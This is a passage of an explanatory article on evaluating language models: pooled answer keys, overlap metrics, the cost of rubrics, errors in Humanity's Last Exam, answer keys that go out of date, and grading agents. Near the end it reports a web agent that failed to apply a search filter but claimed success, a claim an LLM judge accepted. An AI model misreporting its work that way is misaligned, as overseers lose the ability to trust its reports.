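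The answer key for an older collection, TREC-8, proved much more reliable. Built in 1999, the collection has about 525,000 documents and 50 queries, and its key consists of 86,830 human-judged query-document pairs. Voorhees, Soboroff and Lin (2022), in *Can Old TREC Collections Reliably Evaluate Modern Neural Retrieval Models?*, tested whether this key was fair to neural search systems invented two decades later. They pooled results from three neural systems, two newer keyword baselines and 52 old submissions that had not contributed to the first pool. Assessors judged the 3,842 previously unjudged documents in the new pool and found only 158 relevant ones. Adding these to the key hardly changed the ranking of 134 sets of results (Kendall's tau between the old and new rankings was above 0.99).

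The old key was incomplete, but its gaps didn't favor any system much. Voorhees and colleagues attribute this to the depth of the original pool and the variety of systems that contributed to it, including some searches guided by people. The three neural systems were competitive but not the best available, so the result doesn't guarantee that the key is fair to every later system.

Evaluators can also keep the pool open. Nelson, Bhathena and colleagues (2026), in *Incremental Pooled LLM Evaluation for Cost-Effective Retrieval Model Selection*, use GPT-4.1 to judge any new documents that a system returns when it joins the comparison. To see what errors this prevents, they took 11 systems and left out one family at a time, treating as irrelevant any documents that only that family had found. This swapped the order of 10 pairs of systems on a COVID-19 dataset, 8 on a finance dataset, and 1 and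 0 on two others. Judging the new documents removes these errors by design, but the key is no longer fixed and its quality depends on the model judge. On the main ranking measure, the judge and the human labels agreed on the order of 78% to 91% of pairs, and most of the disagreements were small enough to be noise in the human-labeled test.

Pooling is practical because different systems return many of the same documents. Nelson and colleagues needed about 650,000 judgments instead of 1.9 million. Short factual answers also overlap. The 12 systems in the NQ-Open regrading gave 3,612 answers, of which only 1,490 were distinct. But two models almost never write the same paragraph, so a pool of paragraphs would need a new judgment for nearly every output and could not serve as an answer key.

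### Word overlap on long answers

Longer texts vary in both ways, since two people who summarize an article choose different facts as well as different words. *References Matter* (2025) scored human summaries against other human summaries of the same text, and the average ROUGE-L on three datasets was between 25 and 29 out of 100. On one of these datasets, people also gave the human summaries average ratings between 4.2 and 4.7 out of 5 for coherence, accuracy, fluency and relevance. A good summary can therefore have a low overlap score.

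The choice of reference also changed which system appeared to be best. The researchers ranked the summarization systems 100 times, each time using randomly picked human references. With one reference per text, the rankings from BLEU and ROUGE correlated only very weakly to moderately with one another, and some pairs correlated negatively. Rankings from BLEURT, a model trained on human ratings to compare texts, were more stable. Most summarization datasets have just one reference per text, and ROUGE appeared in 79% of the recent summarization papers surveyed in *References Matter*.

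Questions that ask for opinions or experiences are even harder. For *RECOM* (2026), Krishnappa, Das and colleagues collected questions from Reddit's r/AskReddit and used the replies as references, with a median of 14 per question. Five open models with 7 to 10 billion parameters answered 11,528 of the questions. Each answer got the score of its best match among the replies. As a baseline, the researchers scored the same answers against replies to unrelated questions.

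| Measure | Five models | Unrelated question, average |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU-1 (single words) | 21.1 to 22.6 | 16.6 |
| ROUGE-L | 16.7 to 21.8 | 12.3 |

Overlap can therefore distinguish relevant answers from irrelevant ones, but most of the score comes from words that any two Reddit comments might share. The models' BLEU-1 scores hardly differ. On ROUGE-L, the widest gap was between Falcon3, whose answers averaged 15 words, and Granite, whose answers averaged 32. The replies averaged 19 words, so length may account for some of that gap. On the precision version of BERTScore, which compares the meanings of words in context, controlling for length reduced the largest difference between two models from 0.63 standard deviations to 0.09.

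The five models may have been about equally good. Three LLM judges also separated them only weakly, so the small gaps in BLEU and ROUGE scores don't prove that these metrics missed real differences. A better test needs pairs of answers in which people have already picked the better one.

*LFQA-E* (Fan, Ling and colleagues, 2026) provides 7,323 pairs of answers, in English and Chinese, to 1,618 questions that need a paragraph or more. Experts checked a reference answer for each question, and annotators chose the better answer in each pair or declared a tie. ROUGE matched their choices 52.6% of the time, a rule based only on length 47.7%, and a separate group of human graders 79.9%. On the Chinese questions, the length rule did better than ROUGE, at 52.6% to 49.7%. ROUGE would do better on easier comparisons, because these pairs are deliberately close in quality and it almost never produces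 a tie. Grading by meaning helped only somewhat. The best model grader on average, OpenAI's o1-mini from 2024, reached 60.9%.

The annotators in that study extracted the key points from the reference and looked for them in both answers, much as a grader would with a rubric (a list of criteria). This method allows for different wordings, but it still gives no credit for a good point that the reference lacks.

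### Asking only questions with one short answer

The main defense of fixed keys is to write questions that have only one correct answer. SimpleQA, which OpenAI published in 2024, contains 4,326 factual questions written this way. Its writers could not ask where Barack and Michelle Obama met, because "Chicago" and the name of a law firm would both be right. They had to ask which city or which company. A model grader then checks each response against the reference answer and accepts different wordings of it.

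GAIA, a 2023 benchmark of 466 questions for AI assistants, applies the same idea to harder tasks. A question may require searching the web, reading a file and doing a calculation, but its answer is a number, a few words or a short list. The prompt specifies the format, so a script can check the answer by near-exact matching.

This defense is strong but limited. Coverage comes close to 1 for every model, so the ranking no longer depends much on which models write like the annotators, and GAIA shows that a task with a short answer can still be hard. But each task has to end in a fact that everyone would state in the same way. Neither benchmark can test whether a model gives sound advice, explains something well to a beginner, or makes a sensible plan when several are possible. OpenAI left open whether models that do well on SimpleQA's short questions are also accurate in long answers full of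 facts.

The design also changes which questions get asked. Shao and Huang cite an earlier finding that more than half of a sample of real Google queries were ambiguous. A benchmark writer has to drop such queries or rewrite them, for example as "In what year did the first video game called You Don't Know Jack come out?" That question has one answer, 1995, but a model can get full marks without noticing that the user might have meant the film.

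## What does it cost to write reference answers and rubrics?

A question with one short answer can have a complete key, but someone still has to write that answer and make sure it is right. The work has five parts: writing the question, answering it, having other people check the answer, settling disagreements, and repairing faulty questions. The table below shows what each part would cost for a hypothetical set of 200 expert-level questions, assuming that experts cost $100 an hour.

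| Part | Assumption | Hours per question | Cost for 200 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing the question | 1 hour | 1.0 | $20,000 |
| Answering it | 1 hour | 1.0 | $20,000 |
| Independent checking | 2 experts, 1 hour each | 2.0 | $40,000 |
| Settling disagreements | 20% of questions, 1.5 hours each | 0.3 | $6,000 |
| Repair | 15% of questions, 2 hours each | 0.3 | $6,000 |
| Total | | 4.6 | $92,000 |

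All five parts grow with the number of questions. Greater expertise raises the hourly rate and makes independent checkers harder to find. Longer outputs mainly add time for answering and checking, since anyone can check a date in a minute but a long report may take hours. Discarded questions also raise the cost of each usable one, from $460 to roughly $920 if half are unusable.

The developers pay this $92,000 once, however many models they test. Spread over 50 models, it comes to $9.20 per graded answer, and testing more models lowers that figure further. Checking is the largest expense and the easiest to cut. If each checker spent five minutes on a question instead of an hour, the total would fall by 40%, to about $55,000.

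### Wrong answers in Humanity's Last Exam

*Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) presents HLE, a set of 2,500 very hard questions from many academic fields. The prize pool was $500,000, with $5,000 for each of the best 50 questions and $500 for each of the next 500. That averages $200 per question across the full set. The true cost was higher, because prizes don't cover the time of reviewers, organizers or the many writers who won nothing. The organizers did not expect reviewers to verify a solution if that would take more than five minutes.

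Short checks were especially risky here because the organizers wanted questions that models could not answer. They first ran submissions on several leading models and rejected those the models got right. A question with a wrong reference almost always passes this filter, since a model that answers it correctly won't match the reference. Suppose people submit 1,000 questions and 50 have wrong references. If the models solve 80% of the 950 sound questions, 190 of those remain, along with nearly all of the 50 faulty ones. The filter has raised the share of faulty questions from 5% to about 21%.

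Audits of the real exam found similar error rates. FutureHouse, a company that builds AI agents for scientific research, judged about 29% of the biology and chemistry questions to have incorrect or misleading answers, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*. Phan and colleagues estimated expert disagreement at 15.4% for all the public questions and about 18% for a subset on biology, chemistry and health. The second figure rises to 25% if a single dissenting expert is enough to flag a question. Some of the difference between 18% and 29% may therefore come from the rule for settling disagreements.

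*HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) is the most thorough correction so far. Outside experts reviewed each question, its reference answer and the worked solution that comes with it. Several models also attempted each question eight times, and in-house experts then decided whether it could stay as it was. If a question looked repairable, two independent expert teams each proposed a correction, and the in-house experts chose one or combined them.

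| Outcome | Questions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted unchanged | 668 | 26.7% |
| Repaired | 1,143 | 45.7% |
| Still uncertain | 689 | 27.6% |

This doesn't mean that 73% of the references were wrong, because some repairs changed only the rationale, which doesn't affect scores. The team also attempted repairs in only five fields where experts can settle what is correct: mathematics, physics, chemistry, biomedicine and computer science. Many of the uncertain questions come from engineering, the humanities and other fields where the team could not reach a firm verdict.

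The models' scores give a better estimate of how many questions the repair changed. On text-only questions where it had changed the wording or the reference, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 14.4% to 52.5%, a gain of 38 points. On all text-only questions, accuracy rose by about 10 points. If GPT-5.2 performed the same on the unchanged questions, the changed ones made up 10/38 of the set, or about 26%. The same calculation for six other models gives 24% to 29%. Some of these changes only fixed notation, but the uncertain questions may contain further errors.

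One wrong reference answered a question about speculative decoding, a technique in which one model drafts text and another accepts or rejects each word. The question asked how often the second model should accept the draft if both are the same model. The reference answer was a rate below 1, because calculations on graphics chips can differ slightly. Zhai and colleagues changed it to exactly 1, the theoretical rate. An engineer who had run the test on real hardware might defend the original answer, so a careful writer would have specified whether the question was about the theoretical rate or the measured one.

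The corrections raised the seven models' overall scores by 8 to 12 points but did not change their ranking. They narrowed some gaps, including Gemini 3 Pro's lead over GPT-5.2, which shrank from 7.1 points to 4.9. The gains may be slightly too large because the audit used models. An expert has more reason to look for a mistake where several models disagree with the reference than where they repeat it, so errors that the models share with the key are more likely to go uncorrected.

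### How a rubric works

A reference answer would cost far more to write for a long report than for an exam question, so benchmarks for long reports usually use a rubric instead. Experts list what a good answer should contain and which mistakes it should avoid, and give each criterion a weight. A judge, usually an LLM, decides whether the answer meets each criterion, and a program adds up the results.

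*ResearchRubrics* (Sharma, Zhang and colleagues, November 2025) applies this method to deep research agents, which search the web in many steps and write a report on what they find. Each criterion has a weight from −5 to +5. A weight of +4 or +5 marks something the report must contain, and a weight of −4 or −5 marks an error serious enough to invalidate it. The judge scores each criterion 1 if the report satisfies it, 0.5 if it partly does and 0 if it doesn't.

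score = sum of (weight × verdict) over all criteria / sum of the positive weights

Suppose a user with a budget of $25 a month asks which of two subscription plans to choose. This example adapts a scenario from another benchmark, LifeSearch, and uses invented weights.

| Criterion | Weight | Verdict | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommends one of the two plans | +5 | 1 | 5 |
| States that Plan A cost $20 a month on June 30, 2026 | +4 | 1 | 4 |
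| Explains how the price supports the recommendation | +3 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Compares the plans in a table | +1 | 0 | 0 |
| Presents an annual fee as a monthly fee | −4 | 0 | 0 |

The positive weights add up to 13, so the score is 10.5/13, or 0.81. The last criterion describes a mistake, and a verdict of 0 means the answer didn't make that mistake. If it had, the score would have been 6.5/13, or 0.50. If the judge could not give partial credit, the explanation would have earned nothing and the original score would have been 9/13, or 0.69.

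*LifeSearch* (Wang, Jin and colleagues, October 2026) uses a simpler scheme, with weights from 0 to 1 and only pass-or-fail grades. It has 203 research tasks from everyday life and office work, about half in Chinese and half in English.

Either version largely solves the wording problem, but each criterion has to be precise enough for a judge to apply without doing its own research. LifeSearch's writers had to limit each criterion to one requirement and specify units, dates and tolerances. If a request asks for "about 100 words", the criterion might accept 80 to 120. They also had to look up and verify the facts in advance. About 40% of the criteria specify a number, an event or a document, so a large part of the rubric is a set of short reference answers.

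### About an hour per criterion

Both benchmarks report their labor, which makes it possible to compare them.

| | ResearchRubrics | LifeSearch |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 101 | 203 |
| Criteria | 2,593 | 4,014 |
| Criteria per task | 25.7 | 19.8 |
| Hours of human work | over 2,800 | over 4,500 |
| Hours per task | 28 | 22 |
| Minutes per criterion | 65 | 67 |

The two projects had different staff, languages and scoring rules but needed almost the same time per criterion. These averages include reviews and revisions, so drafting a single criterion takes less than an hour. Neither project reports what it paid. At the $100 an hour assumed earlier, a task would cost $2,200 to $2,800, five to six times as much as an exam question in the invented budget.

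Most of that time probably goes into getting people to agree on the criteria. In ResearchRubrics, one person drafted the task and its rubric, a second worked with the first until both were satisfied, and a third did a final review. These experts had strong backgrounds in science or engineering and chose topics they knew, but they were not specialists in each task's subject. Rubrics that only a surgeon or a tax lawyer can write would cost more. LifeSearch's writers also revised their criteria after inspection, then looked for flaws in tasks with very low scores and tightened tasks that were too easy.

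Even with this much work, judges don't apply the criteria perfectly. Sharma and colleagues had nine people grade 303 reports and compared their verdicts with those of three model judges. With two possible verdicts, macro F1 was between 0.72 and 0.76, where 1 is perfect and guessing would give about 0.5. They cite 0.709 for HealthBench, OpenAI's rubric-based benchmark of health conversations, so the result is typical of the method. When the judges could also give partial credit, macro F1 fell to between 0.53 and 0.57. Some of that drop is expected with three classes instead of two, but it is still a reason to write criteria that a report either meets or doesn't.

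For LifeSearch, two or three experts graded each of 20 reports, on 402 criteria in total. They initially disagreed on 65 criteria (16%) and settled these by discussion. The average kappa between pairs of experts before discussion was 0.715. The best of the 11 judge configurations, based on Gemini 3.1 Pro, matched the final verdicts 84% of the time, so it was wrong about as often as the experts had initially disagreed.

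An error rate of 16% matters a lot for one report but much less for a whole benchmark. If a task has 20 equally weighted criteria, and the judge's errors are independent and as often too lenient as too strict, the error in one report's score has a standard deviation of about 9 points. For the average over 203 tasks, the standard deviation is only 0.6 points. Real errors are partly systematic, so averaging reduces them less than this. Still, when people ranked complete reports from seven systems on 30 tasks, their overall ranking differed from the rubric's on only two of the 21 pairs of systems.

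### What a rubric leaves out

Like a list of reference answers, a rubric gives no credit for a sound point that its writers left out. LifeSearch's guidelines are meant to allow for valid alternatives. Criteria for a recommendation should test whether the answer compares the options and respects the user's constraints, and a criterion that names a particular example should be optional unless the user asked for it. However, "optional" is only a label for the judge. The score depends on the weights, so an answer that recommends an equally good alternative still loses the weight of the criterion that names the example.

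Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RubricAtlas*, measured how much a rubric can miss if it relies on one expert's view of a subject. They collected 3,079 Chinese financial research reports from 64 institutions and sorted them into 99 types, such as reports on the operations of oil and gas producers. For each type, models extracted the analytical questions that recur across reports on different companies. For oil and gas producers, one question is what advantage a producer has over comparable firms and whether it can last. The 99 types have 921 questions in total, which the models divided into 8,160 yes-or-no criteria.

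A single expert report addressed only about half of the questions for its type. The researchers then graded ten research agents using only the questions found in a limited number of randomly chosen reports per type and compared the results with those from the full set.

| Reports per type | Share of questions covered | Kendall's tau with the full ranking | How often the top agent changed |
|---|---|---|---|
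| 1 | 51% | 0.69 | 24% |
| 3 | 79% | 0.79 | 0% |
| 10 | 96% | 0.95 | 0% |

With one report per type, the choice of report changed which agent came first in about a quarter of the trials. Using fewer questions explains part of this, but equally small sets of randomly chosen questions changed the leader only 7% of the time, so the choice of expert also matters. Agents scored 10.5 points higher on average when the questions came only from the report a task was based on, perhaps because the task's wording prompted them to cover the same ground.

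The full set is not complete either. Its builders usually dropped a question if fewer than three reports addressed it, so the set can omit an unusual but valuable line of analysis. And a particular user may not need the answer to a question that most analysts ask. The criteria also test only whether an analysis is present, so a report with wrong figures can pass.

Writing general criteria once and reusing them reduces the work needed for each task. *DEER* (Han, Kim and colleagues, 2026) uses the same 101 criteria for 50 report-writing tasks, based on 80 existing standards for professional and academic reports. This makes scores comparable across tasks, but general criteria don't specify which theory a physics report should discuss. Experts therefore also wrote guidance on the content each task required, and a second expert in the same field reviewed it. Because the tasks were adapted from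 HLE questions, the experts also had to go through the original answers and rationales.

### Can models write the criteria?

If models can apply a rubric, they might also be able to write one, which would remove most of the cost. The main objection is that this is circular. When a model writes the criteria and similar models grade the answers, no answer loses points for a flaw that all the models overlook, and a mistake they share can become a requirement.

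When Sharma and colleagues had a model expand human-written criteria with extra qualifiers and examples, macro F1 between judges and people fell from 0.72–0.76 to 0.51–0.56. The extra text probably changed the meaning of the criteria. Adding short examples to the original criteria raised macro F1 by one to three points. These results give some reason for caution about model-written criteria, but the experiment tested a model that rewrote existing ones. A model that writes its own and then discards the bad ones could do better.

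Luan, Sun and colleagues (2026) took that approach in *FinResearchBench II*. They collected 104 questions from users of a financial research service and had ten commercial products write a report on each. Models then drafted 14,450 criteria from these reports, and three model judges applied each criterion to all ten reports on its question. The researchers kept a criterion only if all three judges agreed on every report and if some reports passed it while others failed. The first condition left 3,687 criteria, and the second reduced these to 2,600.

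Three financial analysts, with about ten years of experience, each graded 4,052 pairs of a criterion and a report to test whether the model judges could replace human graders. The analysts' majority verdict matched the models' in 90% of cases. On average, a model agreed with an analyst slightly more than two analysts agreed with each other (kappa of 0.69 against 0.62). At an assumed two minutes each, the analysts' 12,156 judgments took about 400 hours, compared with over 2,800 hours for the nearly equal number of criteria in ResearchRubrics.

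The saving is large, but the analysts tested only whether models apply the criteria as people do, not whether the criteria cover what matters. If all ten reports fail to mention that a company's auditor has resigned, the models are unlikely to write a criterion about it, because they draft their criteria from those reports. The second filter would remove any such criterion, since every report would fail it. The filter removed 31 criteria for that reason, and 1,056 because every report passed. Requiring unanimity also favors simple checks over judgments of insight, on which the judges were less consistent when they regraded the same report.

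Luan and colleagues call the surviving criteria "gold", by which they mean reproducible and informative, not independently proven correct. When they removed each judge in turn, the ranking of products hardly changed, and they found no sign that the GPT or Gemini judge favored its own company's product. This is good evidence against favoritism, but removing one judge at a time can't reveal a gap that all three share.

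This objection applies less to RubricAtlas because its questions come from reports by human analysts. The method reuses expert work that financial institutions have already paid for, so fields without thousands of comparable reports can't copy it. Models did the sorting and abstracting, which introduced some errors. The first author, a finance graduate student, checked 297 of the links between questions in the reports and the general questions and found 78% faithful, 15% partly faithful and 7% unfaithful. On 300 verdicts, many of them chosen because the two model judges disagreed, the same author agreed with one judge 74% of the time and the other 72%. An independent check by experienced analysts would be more convincing.

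Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2026) argue in *DeepRubric* that a model asked to write criteria for an existing question has to guess what the user needs, and may miss points that the available documents could address. Their method instead gathers documents before it writes the research task. A model starts with a broad topic, searches a collection of documents and splits the topic into narrower questions, each backed by documents. It then turns the narrowest questions into criteria and writes a task that asks for exactly that information. A second model checks the result. This produced 9,064 tasks with rubrics, without any expert annotation.

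The researchers used these tasks to train a small model, which did about as well as a comparable earlier one with about one-thirteenth of the computing time for reinforcement learning. So the criteria carry useful information about quality, but this doesn't show that they can rank two strong systems correctly. Like SimpleQA, the method chooses questions to suit the key, which limits its use for benchmarks because it can't supply a rubric for a question that a user has already asked.

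## What happens when the right answer changes after it was written down?

SelfAware, a dataset released in 2023, gives China as the answer to "What is the most populous country in the world?" The right answer is now India, so this key favors outdated models over up-to-date ones. The example comes from *When Benchmarks Age* (Jiang, Chang and colleagues, 2025), which tests how outdated five popular datasets have become and how that affects the scores of eight models.

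They first used a model to pick out the time-sensitive questions, which have a verifiable answer that can change. In July 2025 they searched the web for the current answer to each one. A model judge then decided which answers stated the same fact, so differences in wording did not count as changes.

Two of their measures matter most here. The Dataset Drift Score is the share of time-sensitive questions whose reference differs from the current fact. The Evaluation Misleading Rate is the share on which a model gives the current fact and the key marks it wrong. For N time-sensitive questions, with reference y, current fact y* and model answer ŷ:

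drift score = number of questions where y ≠ y* / N

misleading rate = number of questions where ŷ = y* and ŷ ≠ y / N

Here is a small example with five questions, of which only the first is real.

| Question | Reference (y) | Current fact (y*) | Model's answer (ŷ) | Key's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most populous country | China | India | India | Wrong |
| Mayor of a town | Lee | Ortiz | Lee | Right |
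| Number of cars a company sells | 5 | 6 | 7 | Wrong |
| Holder of a sprint record | Adams | Adams | Adams | Right |
| Seats on a city council | 40 | 40 | 45 | Wrong |

The reference is outdated for the first three questions, so the drift score is 3/5, or 60%. Only the first question counts toward the misleading rate, which is 1/5, or 20%. The model scores 40% by both the key and the current facts, because the key marks its current answer about India wrong and its outdated answer, which omits Ortiz, right. An outdated key can therefore give a plausible total even when some individual verdicts are wrong.

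### How much of a key is outdated?

The table shows the published results, with GPT-4o-mini as the example model. The last column is the model's misleading rate multiplied by the time-sensitive share of the dataset.

| Dataset | Time-sensitive questions | Drift score | Misleading rate | Points lost on the whole dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (2017) | 251 (2.2%) | 37% | 20% | 0.4 |
| BoolQ (2019) | 450 (13.8%) | 64% | 17% | 2.4 |
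| Natural Questions (2019) | 798 (10.2%) | 24% | 24% | 2.5 |
| TruthfulQA (2022) | 160 (19.6%) | 37% | 23% | 4.5 |
| SelfAware (2023) | 276 (11.2%) | 28% | 22% | 2.5 |

The published drift scores run from 24% to 64%, but both extremes conflict with the paper's other results. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, GPT-4o-mini gave the current answer to 77.8% of the questions. That answer contradicted the reference on 17.1% of all questions and matched it on 60.7%, so at most about 39% of the references can be outdated, not 64%. On Natural Questions, the model's answer matched either the reference or the current fact, but not both, about 35% of the time. That can only happen where the two differ, so drift there is at least about 35%, not 24%. Both doubtful scores equal another model's accuracy on the same dataset, which suggests a copying error. The remaining three scores lie between 28% and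 37%, so "about a third" is a safer summary than the published range.

These percentages cover only time-sensitive questions, which make up 1,935 of the 25,705 questions in the five datasets, or 7.5%. A peer reviewer of Jiang and colleagues' paper calculated that outdated references make up only 0.8% to 8.8% of each dataset, and accounting for the BoolQ error lowers the top figure to about 7%. The researchers replied that the bias arises only within the time-sensitive subset and is large there. Both are right, because the error in an overall score should be a few points at most, but these keys can't reliably show whether a model is up to date.

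A few points can still matter when models are close. On BoolQ's time-sensitive questions, Llama 3 8B beats Qwen2.5 14B by 66% to 59% when scored against the answer key, but Qwen leads by 64% to 54% when scored against current facts. Over the whole dataset, this changes the gap between the two models by about 2.3 points.

A dataset's release date is a poor indicator of the age of its answers. SelfAware is the newest of the five, but it includes questions from older datasets, and more than a quarter of its time-sensitive references were outdated two years after its release.

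The drift scores are probably somewhat too high, because an error in the web search usually looks like a changed answer. Three annotators checked 105 of the retrieved answers and found 89.5% accurate. If every inaccurate answer counted as drift, a true rate of 27% would appear as 37%. However, the filter let in some questions whose answers don't change, which lowers the scores.

The misleading rates, however, are probably too low for current models. Seven of the eight models tested were open models with 14 billion parameters or fewer, the eighth was GPT-4o-mini, and all date from 2024 or earlier. The more up to date a model's answers are, the more often they contradict an old key. A model that always found the current fact would have a misleading rate equal to the drift score, because its answer to every outdated question would be marked wrong.

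### Putting a date in the question

The simplest remedy is to state the date in the question. If the question asks which country had the most people in January 2020, the answer will stay China. *ViAdminShift* (2026), a Vietnamese benchmark about a 2025 administrative reform, names TimeQA and TempReason as tests that state the time in this way.

A question that specifies a date needs almost no upkeep, unless someone corrects the historical record. It also works best for comparing models over time, since a model from 2023 and one from 2026 can be graded on the same questions and key. But it doesn't test whether a model's knowledge is current. A model with no training data from after 2020 can get full marks on questions about 2020, while users who ask who runs a company rarely want to know who ran it then. The fixed answers can also leak into training data.

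*ViAdminShift* uses questions about the present and stores the old answer next to the new one. It also includes places that the reform left unchanged. A grader can then distinguish a model with outdated knowledge from one that never knew the answer, instead of just marking both wrong. The question format also matters. On evolveQA, another benchmark that *ViAdminShift* cites, models often chose the current answer from a list but gave an outdated one when they had to write it themselves.

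### Updating the answers on a schedule

FreshQA, described in *FreshLLMs* (Vu, Iyyer and colleagues, 2023), keeps its questions and updates the reference answers when the world changes. Its 600 questions fall into four equal groups: those whose answers never change, those whose answers change over several years ("How many vehicle models does Tesla offer?"), those whose answers change within a year ("What is Brad Pitt's most recent movie as an actor?"), and those with a false premise that the model must point out.

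The designers planned for upkeep from the start by leaving out questions whose answers were likely to change more than once a week and giving each remaining question a date for its next review. Editors sometimes have to reclassify a question as well as change its answer. For example, "How long has Elon Musk been married to his current spouse?" had a false premise in 2023, but it would become an ordinary question if he married again.

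On the project's page, FreshLLMs, its editors promise updates weekly or on request. A later copy at Ecosyste.ms, a catalog of open-source software, lists 54 dated versions between February 2024 and May 2025, with one gap of nearly seven weeks. That is a good record for manual work, but answers in a test of this kind can go out of date between updates.

Software could do some of the checking. Jiang and colleagues spent $49.53 on looking up current answers to the 798 time-sensitive questions in Natural Questions, about six cents each. With roughly one lookup in ten wrong, it would be risky to copy the results straight into the key. A safer use is to flag the questions where the web and the reference disagree and let a person decide. (Search-augmented judges are an alternative to updating the key.)

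Updating the answer key makes scores harder to compare. Vu and colleagues advise researchers to use the latest version, as close to its release as possible. But a model that hasn't changed can lose points from one month to the next, and a newer model's higher score may partly reflect a different key. To compare two models fairly, researchers have to run both at about the same time and grade them with the same version of the key. They can regrade old outputs against a newer key if the model had no web access, but outputs from a model with web access should be graded against the key from the day it searched.

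Another problem with keeping the questions fixed is that models can get many of them right without looking anything up. Even an outdated answer is sometimes right again. *Succession* won the Emmy for best drama in 2020 and was again the latest winner when Vu and colleagues were writing, so a model trained in 2021 could have answered correctly by luck. In *LiveNewsBench*, Zhang, McKeown and Muresan (2026) found that Gemini 3 Pro scored 74.3% on FreshQA without internet access, and 46.8% on its fast-changing questions alone.

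### Asking about recent news

A benchmark can keep replacing its old questions instead of updating them. RealTimeQA did this with weekly news quizzes, adding about 30 questions a week according to *OKBench* (2025). The updates ended in December 2023, according to *HalluLens* (2025), and a later paper on time-sensitive questions attributes this to the cost of manual curation.

Zhang and colleagues automate most of that work. Their software takes major events from Wikipedia, collects news articles about each one and has GPT-5.1 write a question and answer that require more than one article. The model then answers the question again from the articles, and the software discards the question if the two answers disagree. Finally, one of the researchers accepts or rejects the remaining questions until 200 have been accepted. This human step still matters, because the researcher rejected about 15%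 of the questions that had passed the automatic checks.

A release costs about $700 and has over 1,100 questions, including those meant for training. The researchers plan a new one every quarter. Without internet access, Gemini 3 Pro scored only 20.5% on the 200 checked questions, so this test is much better than FreshQA at showing whether a model can find new information. But it doesn't keep up with changing answers, because its instructions exclude any question whose answer may change, such as one about a running death toll.

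Every release is effectively a new exam, which makes progress hard to measure. If the best score falls from 90% to 85%, the new questions may be harder. The organizers would have to run some of the same models on both sets to find out. LiveBench, which covers mathematics, coding and other subjects, replaces only about one-sixth of its questions each month, according to *Position* (2026). Neighboring versions therefore share most questions, but versions six months apart share hardly any.

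*LiveSearchBench* (2025) creates new questions by comparing two copies of Wikidata, a public database of facts. One set covers only facts added between the May and August 2025 copies. This method uses structured data instead of news articles, but it still produces a new set of questions each time.

### Generating the answer from a database

If the facts are already in a database, the question can stay the same while software looks up the answer. *Harnessing Temporal Databases for Systematic Evaluation of Factual Time-Sensitive Question-Answering in LLMs* (Kim, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses databases that record when each fact became true and when it stopped being true. A row might list Obama as president of the United States from 2009 to 2017. Since a country has only one president at a time, the country, the office and a date determine the name.

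One method uses software to write a database query and GPT-4o to turn the query into an ordinary question. Running the query gives the reference answer. For example, one question asks which president of Brazil left office exactly four months before May 1, 2019, and the query returns Michel Temer. When a new president is added to the database, rerunning the query for the current president updates the answer key. The same data can produce questions about specific dates, whose answers stay fixed so that results can be compared between years.

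The stored dates let graders catch date errors that they would miss with a key containing only names. On questions about current facts from Wikipedia, eight models gave the right answer 56.9% of the time on average, but only 35.2% of the answers also had the right dates.

Somebody still has to keep the database up to date, and the automatic steps make mistakes. GPT-4o correctly translated 91.5% of the queries into questions, so some questions don't quite match their queries. For questions that require several steps, Kim and colleagues compared the automatic verdicts on 125 responses with manual ones and found a precision of 0.95 and a recall of 0.87. The method also works only for facts that fit into a table.

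The answers to many financial questions change quickly. *LiveSearch* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) pairs each question with a small program that fetches the answer from a financial data service every day. A typical question asks for a company's closing share price on the latest trading day. Over three days in September 2026, 76 of 109 answers (70%) changed at least once. Answers copied from the day before were wrong for 66 questions on the second day and 68 on the third, even though the grading allowed for rounding.

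Because answers change this fast, the software saves a dated copy of the whole key every day. Models on the same leaderboard must answer the same questions and be graded against the same day's copy. A study of change over time keeps the questions fixed and grades each answer by the key for its own date. Even then, the total score can hide changes in individual verdicts. DeepSeek V4 Pro got 57 of 85 questions right on both September 14 and September 16, but 11 verdicts had gone from right to wrong and another 11 from wrong to right. It gained six points on questions whose answers differed between the two dates and lost six on questions whose answers stayed the same, so the changing key explains only part of the change in verdicts.

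The daily upkeep needs no people, but it depends on a commercial service that outside researchers can't freely use, so they can check the saved keys but can't generate new ones. The service's definitions also determine which answers count as correct. For a rarely traded Hong Kong stock, the service defines the "latest trading session" as the last day on which anyone bought shares, while public websites show the latest calendar day and a volume of zero. A model that reports the website's figure gets no credit, although some investors would have read the question the same way.

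## Why are fixed answer keys harder to write for the work of agents?

Grading is harder when the task is to do something than when it is to report a fact. A program can look up a share price, even though it changes every day, and compare it with the number a model wrote. In one test, researchers told an agent in a simulated shop to buy the cheapest cereal with a graphic character on the box. The agent found the right product, Cocoa Puffs, put it in the cart, told the user its name and stopped. An LLM judge passed the run, although the agent had not bought anything.

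Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues (2025), in *AGENTREWARDBENCH*, describe this case and write an agent's trajectory as

o₁, (r₁, a₁), o₂, (r₂, a₂), …, oₙ

Each o is an observation, such as a screenshot of a web page. Each a is an action, such as a click, and r is the reasoning the model wrote before taking it. The action changes the page, which gives the next observation. The agent's closing message is only a small part of this record. In an office task from the same study, an agent failed several times to apply a search filter, then wrote that it had succeeded. The judge repeated this claim and passed the run.

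An answer key for an agent's work has to separate successful sequences of actions from failed ones, and there are many of both. An agent can fill in a form with eight fields in 8! = 40,320 different orders and produce the same record each time. The websites and programs the agent uses may also change after someone writes the key. And an agent can do what the user asked while causing damage. If it buys the requested product and three others, a check that the order includes the requested product will still pass.

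Benchmarks deal with this by recording the steps a person took, checking the agent's answer or the state it left behind, or running software tests on its code.

### Recorded paths

Shahnovsky and Dror (2026), in *AI Planning Framework for LLM-Based Web Agents*, recorded paths for WebArena, a benchmark of 812 tasks on working copies of sites such as a shop, a forum and a code-hosting service. The two researchers did the tasks themselves and wrote down every action. They finished 794 and left out 18 because they weren't sure how to complete them. An LLM then matches the agent's steps with the human ones by meaning, and the score for a task is

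step success = human steps that the agent also took / all human steps

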